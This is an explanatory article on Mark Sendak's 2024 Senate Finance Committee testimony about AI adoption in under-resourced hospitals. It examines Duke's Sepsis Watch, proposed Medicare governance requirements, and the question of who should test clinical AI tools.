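# Mark Sendak's 2024 Senate testimony on AI in health care

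## The hearing, the witness and the coverage

On February 8, 2024, the United States Senate Committee on Finance held a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence and Health Care: Promise and Pitfalls". Mark Sendak, a physician and data scientist at Duke University, was one of the five witnesses. He argued that rules and recommended practices for the safe use of artificial intelligence (AI), which he called guardrails, help only the few health systems that already use it. He said most American hospitals and clinics lack the money, staff and technology to follow such rules. He asked Congress to strengthen Medicare's controls on AI and to pay for expert help, technology and training so that those hospitals and clinics could start using it.

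The Finance Committee has authority over Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public health programs in the country. Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, covers people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. Hospitals must meet requirements known as conditions of participation before Medicare will pay them. Few hospitals can do without Medicare's money, so a new condition works much like a national rule. The testimony also refers throughout to the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps its patient records. Most clinical AI reaches doctors and nurses through the EHR.

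### Five witnesses and a chairman worried about bias

The printed record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), shows a session of about two hours on a crowded day, with thirteen senators besides the chairman coming and going. The witnesses were:

- Peter Shen, head of digital and automation for North America at the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers, who wanted Medicare to pay for AI services in a predictable way.
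- Sendak, who spoke mainly as co-lead of Health AI Partnership, a group of institutions that develops and spreads good practice for AI in health care.
- Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, who wanted hospitals to have a process for vetting AI tools, and federal money for "assurance labs" that would test tools for organizations unable to do it themselves.
- Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who asked for plain statements of what each algorithm predicts and for independent tests of whether it does so.
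- Katherine Baicker, a health economist and provost of the University of Chicago, who argued that AI could direct care to the patients who would gain most from it.

Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the committee, focused on bias, a narrower concern than the hearing's title suggests. In *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, Wyden (2024) said that "not enough is being done to protect patients from bias in AI". His main example was Obermeyer's 2019 research on an algorithm for choosing which patients should get extra help with their care. The algorithm used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Wyden's remedy was his Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would require health systems to check regularly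 whether the AI tools they build or buy work as intended and do not perpetuate harmful bias. In Sendak's terms, this requirement is a guardrail, and it depends on health systems having people who can do the checking.

Bias became the hearing's main subject early on. Before Baicker had given her opening statement, Wyden, the chairman, pressed Obermeyer for the number of patients affected. Obermeyer said that in 2019 cost-predicting algorithms had affected decisions about some 150 million patients a year. Wyden asked whether 100 million would be a fair figure for the present, and Obermeyer replied only that he believed the algorithms were still in use. Wyden then told his colleagues that, in Obermeyer's judgment, algorithmic bias was still harming 100 million patients, though the figure was Wyden's own guess. Sendak used the pause to add that almost no empirical studies had looked for bias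 against disabled people in the algorithms now in use.

The committee's senior Republican, Mike Crapo of Idaho, could not attend and gave his views in writing. In *Crapo Statement at Hearing on AI in Health Care*, he warned against legislating before Congress understood the technology. He also said that some problems with AI come from providers' lack of experience with it, and wanted federal agencies to address those by expanding "outreach and technical assistance, particularly for lower-resource providers". This was similar to part of what Sendak requested.

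### Sendak and Health AI Partnership

In 2024 Sendak was Population Health and Data Science Lead at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, a unit that builds new technology for Duke's own hospitals and clinics. In *Written Testimony of Mark Sendak*, he reported that since the institute's founding in 2013 his team had put more than 20 AI technologies into clinical care and incubated four companies to sell products built at Duke. He also claimed that the team was the first in the country to use a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) in routine care and the first to use "Model Facts" labels, which are short summaries for clinicians of how an AI tool works, modeled on nutrition labels.

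His best-known example was Sepsis Watch, which monitors adult emergency patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sendak wrote that the system had "dramatically improved" sepsis care at Duke. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* article for this, which is weak support for a clinical claim. Little in his argument to the committee depends on that claim, though.

Sendak was already well known in health policy circles. The Scottsdale Institute's *Mark Sendak, MD, MPP* lists the American Medical Association and the White House science office among the bodies he had advised. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, nominated him to the federal advisory committee on health information technology. According to the UNT Health Science Center's *Mark Sendak, MD, MPP*, he is also a co-inventor of software for spreading machine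 learning applications across health systems. So he knew first-hand what running AI in a hospital takes, and he also belonged to a team that develops products for the market he wanted Congress to support. He told the committee about the four companies.

Sendak said that his views were his own and might not be those of his employer or of Health AI Partnership's members. He spent only a few sentences on Duke's achievements, then recalled that a mentor had asked him in 2018 how to "get AI out of the ivory tower". At that time very few places in the country had experience like Duke's, and hardly anyone was building what would be needed in low-resource settings, such as small rural hospitals or community health centers with little money and few technical staff. He helped launch Health AI Partnership in 2021 in response.

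The partnership began as an education project. Sendak told Senator Tom Carper of Delaware that the founders meant to write the best material they could, give it away and build relationships with the organizations that might use it. They interviewed close to 90 people in health care organizations, identified eight decision points in the life of an AI product and published guides to 31 tasks. By the time of the hearing, the partnership was working with 20 organizations. But Sendak said he had "quickly realized" that education helps only where someone has time for it and enough background to apply it at work. His case to the Senate grew out of that disappointment. He offered one practitioner's experience and no measurements, but he had tried education, the cheaper remedy, first.

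### What he wrote and what he said

Sendak's testimony has four parts. He submitted a written statement, read a shorter version aloud, answered senators' questions in the room, and later replied in writing to further questions from five of them. The written replies are much the longest part, at about seven printed pages against a little over two for the statement. Each senator had his own concerns:

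- Wyden asked what rules AI companies and care providers should follow, and how child welfare agencies should use algorithms.
- Chuck Grassley asked whether CMS was able to set fair prices for AI, and whether AI could reduce medical errors and waste.
- John Cornyn asked about chronic disease and Medicare's costs.
- John Thune asked how experienced organizations might help less experienced ones.
- Sheldon Whitehouse asked about insurance claims data, medical specialty societies and accountable care organizations, which are groups of providers that share in the savings when they keep their patients' costs down.

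Sendak's written and spoken statements follow the same order and share most of their sentences. Most of the cuts in the spoken version are to the spending proposals. In the written version, Sendak called for a national hub-and-spoke network, in which experienced organizations (the hubs) would give operational and technical support to others that are just starting with AI (the spokes). When he spoke, he asked for "technical assistance" without describing the network. He also wrote that without investment in technology for testing AI tools, "a market failure" would keep preventing developers from selling their products efficiently. He still requested the technology in his spoken statement but left out this economic reason.

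The second cut matters more because a market failure is a standard justification for public spending. It implies that buyers and sellers will not solve the problem by themselves. Without that argument, a senator who listened but did not read the written statement heard only an appeal to fairness, that poorer hospitals need help and Congress had helped them before with EHRs. Sendak brought up the hub-and-spoke idea when Carper asked him about best practices, naming Project ECHO, a New Mexico program that works this way for many medical conditions. The market-failure argument did not come up again that morning. In his written answers to Wyden, Sendak linked to the same 2022 article in the health news outlet STAT that he had cited for the argument in his statement.

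A smaller change concerns local AI governance, meaning an organization's own process for choosing, testing, approving, monitoring and retiring AI tools. Sendak wrote that it "will be a core competency" in health care, but said at the hearing that it "needs to be a core competency for health-care organizations". The spoken version turns a prediction into a requirement, which raises the question of who could meet it. He may have just rephrased as he spoke, but when he told Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana later that morning that every organization needed to be able to govern AI locally, Cassidy answered that this seemed impossible.

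### What the senators and the press picked up

Wyden liked the ivory tower line. He had worked as a guide at Stanford's Hoover Tower as a student, and he asked Mello, the next witness and a Stanford professor, to "get us out of the ivory tower, please". Mello asked whether he had literally been in one, and Wyden said he had. He made no other reply to Sendak's statement. He asked Sendak no questions during the session, and the ones he sent afterward were about rules, bias and privacy. Of the senators who questioned Sendak at the hearing, only Ben Cardin of Maryland asked how AI could reach underserved communities.

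Journalists mostly focused on the same subjects as the chairman. Healthcare Dive led with algorithmic bias and insurers' use of algorithms to deny care. It quoted Obermeyer and Mello but did not name Sendak. BenefitsPRO's *Senate committee grapples with AI challenges in health care* (2024) put the same two subjects in its headline. Digital Health Insights' *Experts call for flexible regulation on AI* (2024) opened by reporting that the witnesses wanted rules that could keep up with the technology.

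Trade publications that covered each witness in turn gave Sendak more space. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* devoted five paragraphs to his argument, after long passages on bias, lawsuits against insurers and Mello's advice. Medical Economics summarized all five statements and included his comparison with EHRs. Only MeriTalk, which covers government technology, based a whole story on his claim that guardrails serve the few and on his answer to Cardin.

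Other reporters who mentioned Sendak tended to fit him into a story about payment. KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* summed up the hearing as Democrats wanting regulations and industry wanting money, and placed him at the end of the part about money. Politico's Pulse newsletter did much the same. *Senate weighs AI health care regulations* (Cirruzzo and Leonard, 2024), as reposted by a blog, put him under the heading "Who's paying?" and reported that he had suggested incentive payments like those Congress created for EHRs in 2009. Neither of his statements uses the phrase "incentive payments". He had spoken of federal money for buying EHRs together with 62 regional extension centers, which helped low-resource settings use them. The newsletter mentioned the money but not the centers, the part of his request that distinguished it from Shen's request for reimbursement.

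Institutions took less notice of Sendak. Ahmadi and Perleoni's summary for the Association of American Medical Colleges, *Senate Finance Committee Holds Hearing Examining Use of AI in Health Care*, listed Health AI Partnership among the bodies represented but attributed the call for technical assistance, technology and training to the witnesses in general. Stanford Law School publicized its own professor's appearance in *Stanford Law's Michelle Mello Testifies Before the United States Senate* (2024). Duke and Health AI Partnership do not seem to have issued anything similar. Ferrarin's *AI Shouldn't Stay In 'Ivory Tower,' Health Experts Tell Sens* (2024) credited Sendak's "ivory tower" phrase to "health experts" in its headline and opened with Stanford.

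Timing probably explains much of this. Patients were suing the two largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. They alleged that Humana and UnitedHealthcare had used an algorithm to cut off care. Fierce Healthcare reported that CMS had sent insurers a memo on the subject the same week as the hearing. Denials of care also involved identifiable victims and known companies, which made them more newsworthy than a rural hospital never adopting an AI tool. The reporters also wrote before Sendak had answered the senators' written questions, so they could not draw on the most detailed part of his testimony.

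Senators continued to raise the use of AI to deny care after the hearing. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office publicized her exchange with Mello and Obermeyer in *Warren Calls Out Medicare Advantage Insurers for Using AI to Deny Care* (2024). In May 2026, the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial* announced a resolution to end a Trump administration experiment that lets AI help decide, before treatment, whether traditional Medicare will pay for it.

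## The gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced health systems

Sendak compared adopting AI to driving on a highway. A few organizations are already on the "AI adoption highway", where guardrails keep them from going off the edge. Most have no on-ramp, so better guardrails make no difference to them. For example, a rule that hospitals must test their AI tools is useful to a hospital that has such tools and staff who can test them, but a hospital with neither can comply only by not using AI.

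In his written statement, Sendak gave three reasons why most organizations struggle to adopt AI. Their clinicians are burned out, their margins are "razor thin or negative", and they depend entirely on outside EHR vendors for technical help. He did not explain how each of these hinders adoption, but the links can be inferred. Someone has to take time away from patients to choose a tool and learn to use it. The hospital has to pay for the tool and the staff before it sees any benefit. If its only technical adviser is its EHR vendor, nobody at the hospital can check the vendor's own AI products or connect another company's product to the patient records. A grant would not fix this lack of expertise quickly, since people with the right skills are hard to hire.

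He gave no figures for any of this, and he did not say how many organizations he meant by "most".

### What it takes to run Sepsis Watch

Sendak used Duke as his example of a well-resourced health system. According to the Senate Finance Committee's record, he told Senator Carper that Duke pays engineers, data scientists and project managers to build, install and monitor AI. "That works," he said, but it is "not scalable", and not every organization can or should make that investment.

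*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the work behind Sepsis Watch, Duke's sepsis alert system. Clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, after an earlier alert system had worn staff out with alarms and not improved outcomes. The new project began in April 2016 as a 12-month pilot, and nurses started using the system on November 5, 2018.

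Duke's sepsis system combined the predictive model with a web application, a database with a pipeline to fill it, and custom software for extracting patient data in real time, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a case study of the system. Duke also had plenty of data. Its main hospital has about 80,000 emergency visits a year, and the model drew on 42,000 inpatient stays and 32 million data points, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes whether any patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. To get data out of the EHR that often, Duke's team worked with the vendor, Epic Systems, and built some of the connections itself.

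Before the launch, the team ran a three-month silent trial, in which the system processed live data but did not guide care. During the trial, they fixed problems with data formats and decided how high a patient's risk should be before the system raised an alert. Sendak and colleagues reported that they limited alerts to what one nurse could handle, up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases to see whether the threshold made sense.

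The alerts went to rapid response nurses, who already looked after deteriorating patients across the hospital. The nurse on duty reviewed patients on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about each one who had sepsis or was at high risk. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 more were at high risk. A doctor had to confirm the diagnosis before the nurse could move a patient to the treatment list. These nurses and doctors had rarely dealt with each other before, and in the four weeks before the launch the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building those relationships.

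After the launch, one tool checked that the connections to the EHR were working, and another tracked the model's inputs and outputs for unexpected changes. A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators received weekly reports and approved changes to the system.

Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full time for a year. That figure excludes the many students and clinical trainees who took part. An earlier, much simpler model had cost an estimated $220,000, and Sepsis Watch required considerably more effort. Sendak and colleagues warned that institutions without their own technical staff might face further costs.

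Many small rural hospitals belong to Medicare's "critical access" category, which allows at most 25 inpatient beds, while Duke designed Sepsis Watch to be able to cover 1,500. A 25-bed hospital is unlikely to have a data engineer, or a nurse who can spend part of every shift following up alerts about patients in another department.

The comparison overstates the cost of using AI, because a rural hospital would buy a system rather than develop the model and design the software itself, as Duke did. The hospital would still need to connect the system to its EHR, test it on its own patients, and have staff to act on the alerts and notice when the model stops working. Duke could also spread its costs, because the same infrastructure now supports other machine learning projects, and the institute launched five more in April 2019. A hospital that wants a single tool has to pay for most of the same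 support and gets much less from it.

### Did sepsis care at Duke improve?

Advisory Board's *The promise (and peril) of hospital AI* (2022) summarizes the *Wall Street Journal* article behind Sendak's claim of dramatic improvement. Compliance with the sepsis "bundle", a set of tests and treatments that patients should receive within a few hours, rose from 31% in the 18 months before Sepsis Watch started to 64% in the 15 months after. Sendak told the newspaper that deaths seemed to be down and that Duke was still doing the final analysis. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation also reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle, as measured for CMS.

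That is a large change, but it is hard to say how much of it the AI caused. Duke had no comparison group, and while introducing the model it also retrained nurses, set up new lines of communication and began sending staff weekly figures on their compliance, any of which could have helped. The starting point also depends on the measure. In the 2020 study, 51% of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis had received the three main bundle items on time in the six months to August 2018, well before the launch, which left less room for a large improvement. The two baselines probably differ because Duke used its own definition of sepsis in the study.

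Better compliance may not mean fewer deaths, either. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed the research on whether following the CMS bundle reduces mortality. CIDRAP covered the same question in *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, and reported that the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other groups had asked CMS in 2023 to retire the measure and develop one focused on deaths.

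Sendak and colleagues at Duke stated that their 2020 study had no data on clinical or economic impact and that analyses were under way. They had registered a before-and-after trial with bundle compliance as its main outcome and in-hospital deaths, 8.9% at baseline, among the secondary ones. MedPath, which copies trial registry entries, lists the trial as completed with 32,003 patients. Duke does not seem to have published the results in a journal. A marketing document, *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, gives a 31% reduction in average observed mortality, but this is weak evidence.

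Better evidence that a tool of this kind can help comes from the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, published the month before the hearing, compared results before and after two emergency departments there introduced one. Bundle compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. As far as the paper's authors knew, nobody had previously linked a deep learning model in clinical use to better outcomes for sepsis patients, though Sepsis Watch had been running for five years by then.

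Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether Sepsis Watch predicts sepsis in other places. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied the model to records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They measured how often the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who goes on to develop sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. Sepsis Watch scored between 0.906 and 0.960, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to extend AI beyond academic hospitals.

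*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the preprint by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, gives figures closer to what a nurse would experience. If each site set its threshold so that one alert in five was correct, the model would catch 76% of sepsis cases at the largest emergency department but only 27% at one of the two standalone ones. The model had its best overall score, 0.960, at that same standalone department, so a hospital that bought the tool because of that score could be badly disappointed. The researchers recommended that hospitals run a silent trial before choosing a threshold, and they noted that nobody had yet measured the effect on patients outside Duke. Summa, with 1,300 beds and a research department, is also not a low-resource setting in Sendak's sense.

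Duke very likely improved the process of sepsis care, but no public evidence proves that it improved survival. Sendak's account of how much work an AI tool takes holds up whether or not survival improved. It is harder to say how much patients lose when their hospital doesn't have one.

### Senator Cardin's question about underserved communities

Cardin first asked Obermeyer how to design AI that is fair to underserved communities. Obermeyer said algorithms should predict patients' health instead of copying doctors' past decisions, and that outsiders should test them on new data. Cardin then told Sendak that hospitals and clinics that serve the poor "do not necessarily have the same capacity" and asked how to make AI accessible to them.

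Sendak first addressed Obermeyer's subject, saying that Health AI Partnership had asked ten organizations how they assess algorithms for equity and had received differing answers. He then took up Cardin's point, saying that low-resource settings do not benefit from guardrails because "they are struggling to operate efficiently at baseline". He pointed to the federal money and technical assistance that had helped such places adopt electronic health records.

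His remark about the ten organizations shows that the problem is not confined to poor hospitals, since these organizations were interested enough in AI to join a partnership on it and still had no common method. In *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024) described the attempt to write one. In February 2023 the partnership held a workshop with 77 participants, including people from all ten organizations, on how to judge whether a new AI tool might worsen health inequities. The result was a set of procedures covering the life of an AI tool. Sendak, Kim and colleagues concluded that the investment in staff, skills and data needed to follow them "could be beyond reach for most" organizations. This supports his diagnosis more specifically than anything in his opening statement, but it is a judgment by the people who wrote the procedures rather than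 a measurement.

Even well-funded researchers have left large gaps. Sendak's remark about the lack of studies on disability bias came out of his group's six months of talks with a disability rights organization. He pointed out that disability, like race, is a legally protected status. He did not describe how his group had searched for studies, so the remark is best taken as an informed impression.

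In Duke's later work on Sepsis Watch, Valan and colleagues found that the model's accuracy was similar for Black and White patients in Ohio, but their results include no such comparison for disabled patients. In his written answer to Senator Whitehouse, Sendak proposed using Rhode Island's database of insurance claims from all payers to test AI products on different groups, including by disability status. A state could run these tests once for many hospitals, which would help those that see too few disabled patients to test a tool themselves.

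### Who uses AI and who checks it

Two figures cited at the hearing offer limited evidence of how well the diagnosis fits the country as a whole. Both suggest slow adoption. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada cited a survey in which only 6% of health system executives said they had a strategy for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, though a hospital can use AI without a strategy. Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey said that Medicare paid for fewer than 20 AI services and that most of them had fewer than 1,000 claims nationally in 2023, but much of the AI in hospitals never appears on a bill.

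Predictive AI was already common outside academic centers, so Sendak was wrong if he meant that only a few organizations use any AI at all. Advisory Board reported in 2022 that HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, had a sepsis algorithm across 160 hospitals, and that Kaiser Permanente used a model in 21 hospitals to spot patients about to deteriorate. Both are big organizations with money and technical staff, but EHR vendors supply models to a wider range of hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, examined the second version of a sepsis model that Epic supplies and that hundreds of American hospitals have installed.

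Sendak's claim about the ability to check the model was better supported. In the same study of 227,091 hospital stays at four large health systems, Epic's model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the institution, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also produced many alerts, most of them false. The study advised hospitals to test the model on their own patients and noted that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

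A hospital that depends on its EHR vendor gets AI that it could never have built, but it has no independent way to find out whether that AI works there. Advisory Board reports that a widely used sepsis model set off too many false alarms at Duke, so Duke built its own. A hospital with no data scientists might also notice the false alarms, but it could do little except complain to the vendor or switch the tool off.

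This evidence does not include a national count of the small, rural or poor hospitals, or the community health centers, that use AI or test it. It does suggest that the gap in evaluation is harder to close than the gap in use, because a vendor can add a model to hundreds of hospitals' software much faster than those hospitals can hire people to test it. Mello, who helps vet AI at Stanford, told the committee that most health care organizations still lacked robust review processes, so the evaluation gap probably extends well beyond the poorest organizations.

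AI note-taking tools are likely to follow the same course. They draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, and Sendak told Senator Grassley in writing that organizations were already adopting them to relieve burnout. He also gave burnout as one of the reasons poorer organizations cannot take up AI, so the same problem that hinders them also gives them a reason to buy these tools. A clinic can use such a tool without a central team of nurses, but it needs doctors who read the drafts carefully, and Mello doubted that busy doctors would. Neither witness had figures on how many small hospitals or clinics use these tools, or how many check the notes for errors.

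## What Sendak would require of hospitals and AI companies

Sendak wanted hospitals to check the AI they use. In one sentence of his written statement, he suggested that Medicare could require them to adopt the guardrails that Health AI Partnership had developed. He then turned to spending he considered more urgent. The details come from his written answer to Wyden and from Mello, who made the same proposal more fully.

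### How a Medicare condition would work

In *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools*, Mello (2024) proposed that Medicare and other federal programs require hospitals and clinics to vet any AI tool that affects patient care before they use it, and to have a plan for monitoring it afterward. To make this a condition of participation, CMS would propose a rule, take comments and issue a final version. Inspectors would then check that hospitals complied. CMS uses the Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit, to inspect hospitals against its existing conditions. An inspector might ask for a list of the hospital's AI tools, approval records and recent monitoring reports. A hospital that failed and did not correct the problem could lose its Medicare payments.

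A condition of this kind has a precedent. In 2016, CMS proposed requiring hospitals, including small critical access hospitals, to have programs with designated leaders to prevent infections and ensure the appropriate use of antibiotics (American Hospital Association, 2016). Such a condition makes a hospital organize the work and put someone in charge, but lets it decide many of the details.

That approach would suit AI. Mello warned against writing detailed standards into legislation, because nobody could know which would be best two years later. She also advised Congress to give CMS and other agencies clear authority over AI, since courts increasingly expect such authority when an agency takes on a major question. Without that authority, hospitals might challenge an AI condition in court.

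### Duties for companies and hospitals

Wyden asked what rules AI companies should follow and what to expect of the organizations that use their products. In the Senate Finance Committee's record, Sendak replied that companies should:

- Tell hospitals and the public how they built the tool, what it is for, how it should fit into clinical work, what data they trained it on and how to assess its effect on health inequities.
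- Give clinicians, patients and hospital leaders a way to report harm, regularly publish the harms and the company's response, and immediately warn users of any problem that could hurt patients.
- Help hospitals test and monitor the tool, and advise them how well it should perform at each stage before they go further.

Hospitals would have more requirements to meet. They would set up a formal process for approving AI tools, with closer scrutiny of riskier uses. They would test each tool in three stages, audit their tools periodically and publish some of the results. They would report any significant change in a tool's performance after it went into use, both publicly and to an outside organization that collects such reports nationwide. They would also tell the public which high-risk tools they use, in a form that answers patients' questions. Sendak would focus this last requirement on tools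 that might worsen inequities, deal with high-risk conditions or strongly affect who gets care.

He did not say who would enforce any of this. He was firmer about child welfare agencies, telling Wyden that Congress should require nearly identical disclosures, tests and audits from them and their suppliers. He also offered his own partnership's best practices as an example of what hospitals should adopt. The partnership gives its guides away, so a Medicare requirement based on them would not increase its sales, but it would give the partnership a lot of influence.

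### One tool and three tests

Suppose a community hospital wants to buy a tool that predicts which patients on its wards will become dangerously ill within a day. It admits 3,000 patients a year, and about 100 of them deteriorate in this way. The vendor reports that the tool catches 80% of such patients elsewhere. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The first test uses the hospital's own past data. Staff run the tool on two years of records, which include 200 patients who deteriorated, and the tool identifies 120 of them, or 60%. That is well below the vendor's figure, perhaps because this hospital's nurses record vital signs less often. Under Sendak's scheme, the vendor would already have advised what minimum result justifies going further, and if that minimum is 50%, the tool passes.

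The hospital then runs a silent trial, in which the tool works on live data but clinicians don't see its output. Over three months, the tool catches only 8 of the 25 patients who deteriorate. The staff discover that laboratory results are reaching it hours late. The old records list each result under the time when a nurse took the sample, so the delay didn't show up in them. The hospital fixes the connection and repeats the trial, and the tool catches 15 of 25.

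The third test, continuous monitoring, begins when clinicians start using the tool. A year later, a software update changes the name of a laboratory test, the tool stops receiving that result, and the number of alerts falls by half. A hospital would notice the drop if it tracked its alerts. Otherwise, it might keep trusting a tool that had largely stopped working. Monitoring is difficult, though, because nurses who act on a correct alert may prevent the deterioration, which makes the alert look like a false alarm.

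The example also shows a weakness of local testing. Fifteen out of 25 is 60%, but with so few patients the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. A smaller hospital would have even fewer cases and could learn almost nothing about how well the tool works for groups such as disabled patients. Another problem is that the vendor advises on the passing mark for its own product. The hospital makes the final decision, but without a data scientist it would have little basis for disagreeing.

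### Checking for unequal effects

A tool can pass accuracy tests and still be unfair. The cost-predicting algorithm Obermeyer studied was accurate, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Sendak referred Wyden to Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), the framework of procedures that came out of Health AI Partnership's 2023 workshop. HEAAL's checks cover the whole life of a tool, so a hospital has a chance to catch a badly chosen prediction target as well as unequal accuracy.

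At the workshop, leaders from health care organizations presented real cases of AI they were considering. According to Sendak and colleagues, the organizers wanted a framework that organizations could put into practice immediately. They also invited organizations to try the framework, HEAAL, and send feedback to improve it, so it was still a work in progress when Sendak recommended it.

Sendak told Wyden that Congress could require organizations to follow the HEAAL procedures for certain high-risk uses and publish some of the results. He acknowledged that this would be expensive and asked Congress to provide incentives. The partnership thought that most organizations might be unable to afford the work, so without funding, many would have to break the rule or give up the tools.

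### What clinicians, buyers and patients need to know

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked Sendak about the Model Facts label, Duke's short summary of an AI tool for clinicians. Sendak and three colleagues had published the design in 2020, and he credited it with laying the groundwork for federal rules on algorithm transparency. Warner wanted the label to be right because he worried about first-mover advantage, and he asked whether patients should get a copy too.

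Sendak replied that Duke had designed the label for its own clinicians. A committee deciding whether to buy a tool needs different information, as does a committee that meets a few times a year to decide whether to keep it. He did not describe what documents for other readers would contain, but the differences are easy to imagine. An emergency doctor needs to know what a high score means and which patients the tool doesn't apply to. The buyers need to know where others have tested it and how hard it will be to connect to their records. A patient may mainly want to know whether the hospital is using the tool on them and whether it could delay their care.

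Sendak also said that disclosure need not stop a product from selling. Companies had licensed and were selling Duke's algorithms even though Duke had published Model Facts labels for them.

Warner asked again about patients, and how Medicare could be used to force some standardization. Sendak said the Department of Veterans Affairs was the only health care provider he knew of with a public inventory of its AI. He added that Health AI Partnership was working on a Community Transparency Registry, which would begin with a single use of AI, with Duke as the example. The team would interview community members, hold focus groups and write documents that addressed their concerns.

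It is unclear whether the partnership ever finished the registry, but the plan shows how much work is involved, since it called for interviews and focus groups about just one use of AI. In his answer to Wyden, Sendak would require every hospital to produce useful information for patients about all its high-risk tools.

### Who should do the testing?

Senator Cassidy, a gastroenterologist, asked the panel how to make sure medical AI works. He had considered having AI systems validate other AI systems, letting courts apply broad principles, and asking specialist societies such as the American College of Cardiology to approve tools in their fields. He preferred the last idea, but none of the five witnesses endorsed it.

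Obermeyer compared the problem to drug regulation. A developer would state exactly what its algorithm predicts, and then someone would test it on data it had never seen. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that these tests should cover legally protected groups as well as patients overall. Testers would need only the algorithm's predictions, so the developer could keep its methods secret. He disclosed that he had co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offered free testing of this kind with support from two foundations.

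Mello wanted Congress to fund a network of assurance laboratories to develop standards and test tools. Mello also wanted hospitals to do part of the review, because they are best placed to spot problems in how their own staff use a tool. At Stanford, data scientists check each proposed tool for bias and usefulness, and ethicists interview patients, clinicians and developers about their worries.

Sendak told Cassidy that outside testing on stored data was "necessary but not sufficient" because hospitals differ, and that every organization had to be able to govern AI locally. Cassidy said that seemed impossible. When Sendak began to explain that organizations already govern the quality of their own care, Cassidy told him that "the small little rural hospital isn't going to do it" and moved on to Shen. Cassidy's objection resembled Sendak's opening argument about guardrails.

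In a longer written answer to Senator Thune, Sendak said that a tool's performance depends on a hospital's computer systems, working methods, patients and local diseases, and can change after the hospital has approved the tool. He wrote that central testing "does not scale" because thousands of organizations need to validate and monitor AI and the number of products is growing exponentially. He also warned that tight central control over which products reach the market would stifle innovation. He preferred that experienced organizations help others do their own testing.

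The evidence supports Sendak on how much hospitals differ. In the Ohio study of Sepsis Watch, the share of sepsis cases that the model would catch varied widely even between emergency departments in the same health system. Hospitals could not have used a national test to predict that share for each department.

His argument about scale is weaker. If 1,000 hospitals buy the same product, a central laboratory can test it once for accuracy and bias on a large and varied group of patients. Local testing alone means doing this 1,000 times, often with too few patients to show much. A central laboratory would struggle to repeat its tests inside every hospital and keep monitoring the product afterward, but Mello had not asked for that, or for laboratories to control access to the market. Obermeyer came closer to asking for such control when he told Wyden in writing that developers should meet his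 requirements before anyone used their tools on patients.

A sensible division of labor would have outside laboratories look for errors and biases that are likely to appear everywhere, while hospitals check the connection to their own records, set the threshold for alerts and notice when performance slips. Mello proposed something close to this, and Sendak's reply to Cassidy is consistent with it. A small hospital would still need someone qualified to do the local work.

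### Requiring what most hospitals cannot yet do

Sendak said that Medicare could require hospitals to adopt guardrails, but also that most organizations lack the means to adopt them. A requirement might still help, because it could give a hospital's quality director a strong reason to ask for money. Mello pointed out that federal rules on research with human subjects had similarly made institutions invest in ethical review. CMS has also been willing to expect specialized programs even of very small hospitals, as in its infection-control proposal.

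But a hospital with no money to spare could comply cheaply only by producing paperwork that nobody uses or by switching off its AI. Some hospitals already run models that came with their EHR and have never tested them. If such a hospital switched off its AI, it would protect patients from any bad models but also lose any good ones, and it couldn't tell which were which. Regulators might also hesitate to cut off Medicare payments to a rural county's only hospital, and would then probably accept the paperwork.

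Sendak's written answers reduce the conflict somewhat. Hospitals would give the most scrutiny to the riskiest tools, vendors would have to help with testing, and "market incentives" would support the purchase of testing infrastructure. But he also wanted incentives to reward organizations that successfully adopt best practices, and places like Duke would receive them first. He never said whether the help should come before the requirement. The requirement would be reasonable if small hospitals already had a source of help and could rely partly on results from an outside laboratory or a larger hospital. Without that help, it would probably widen the gap that Sendak wanted to close.

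### Where these ideas stood in December 2026

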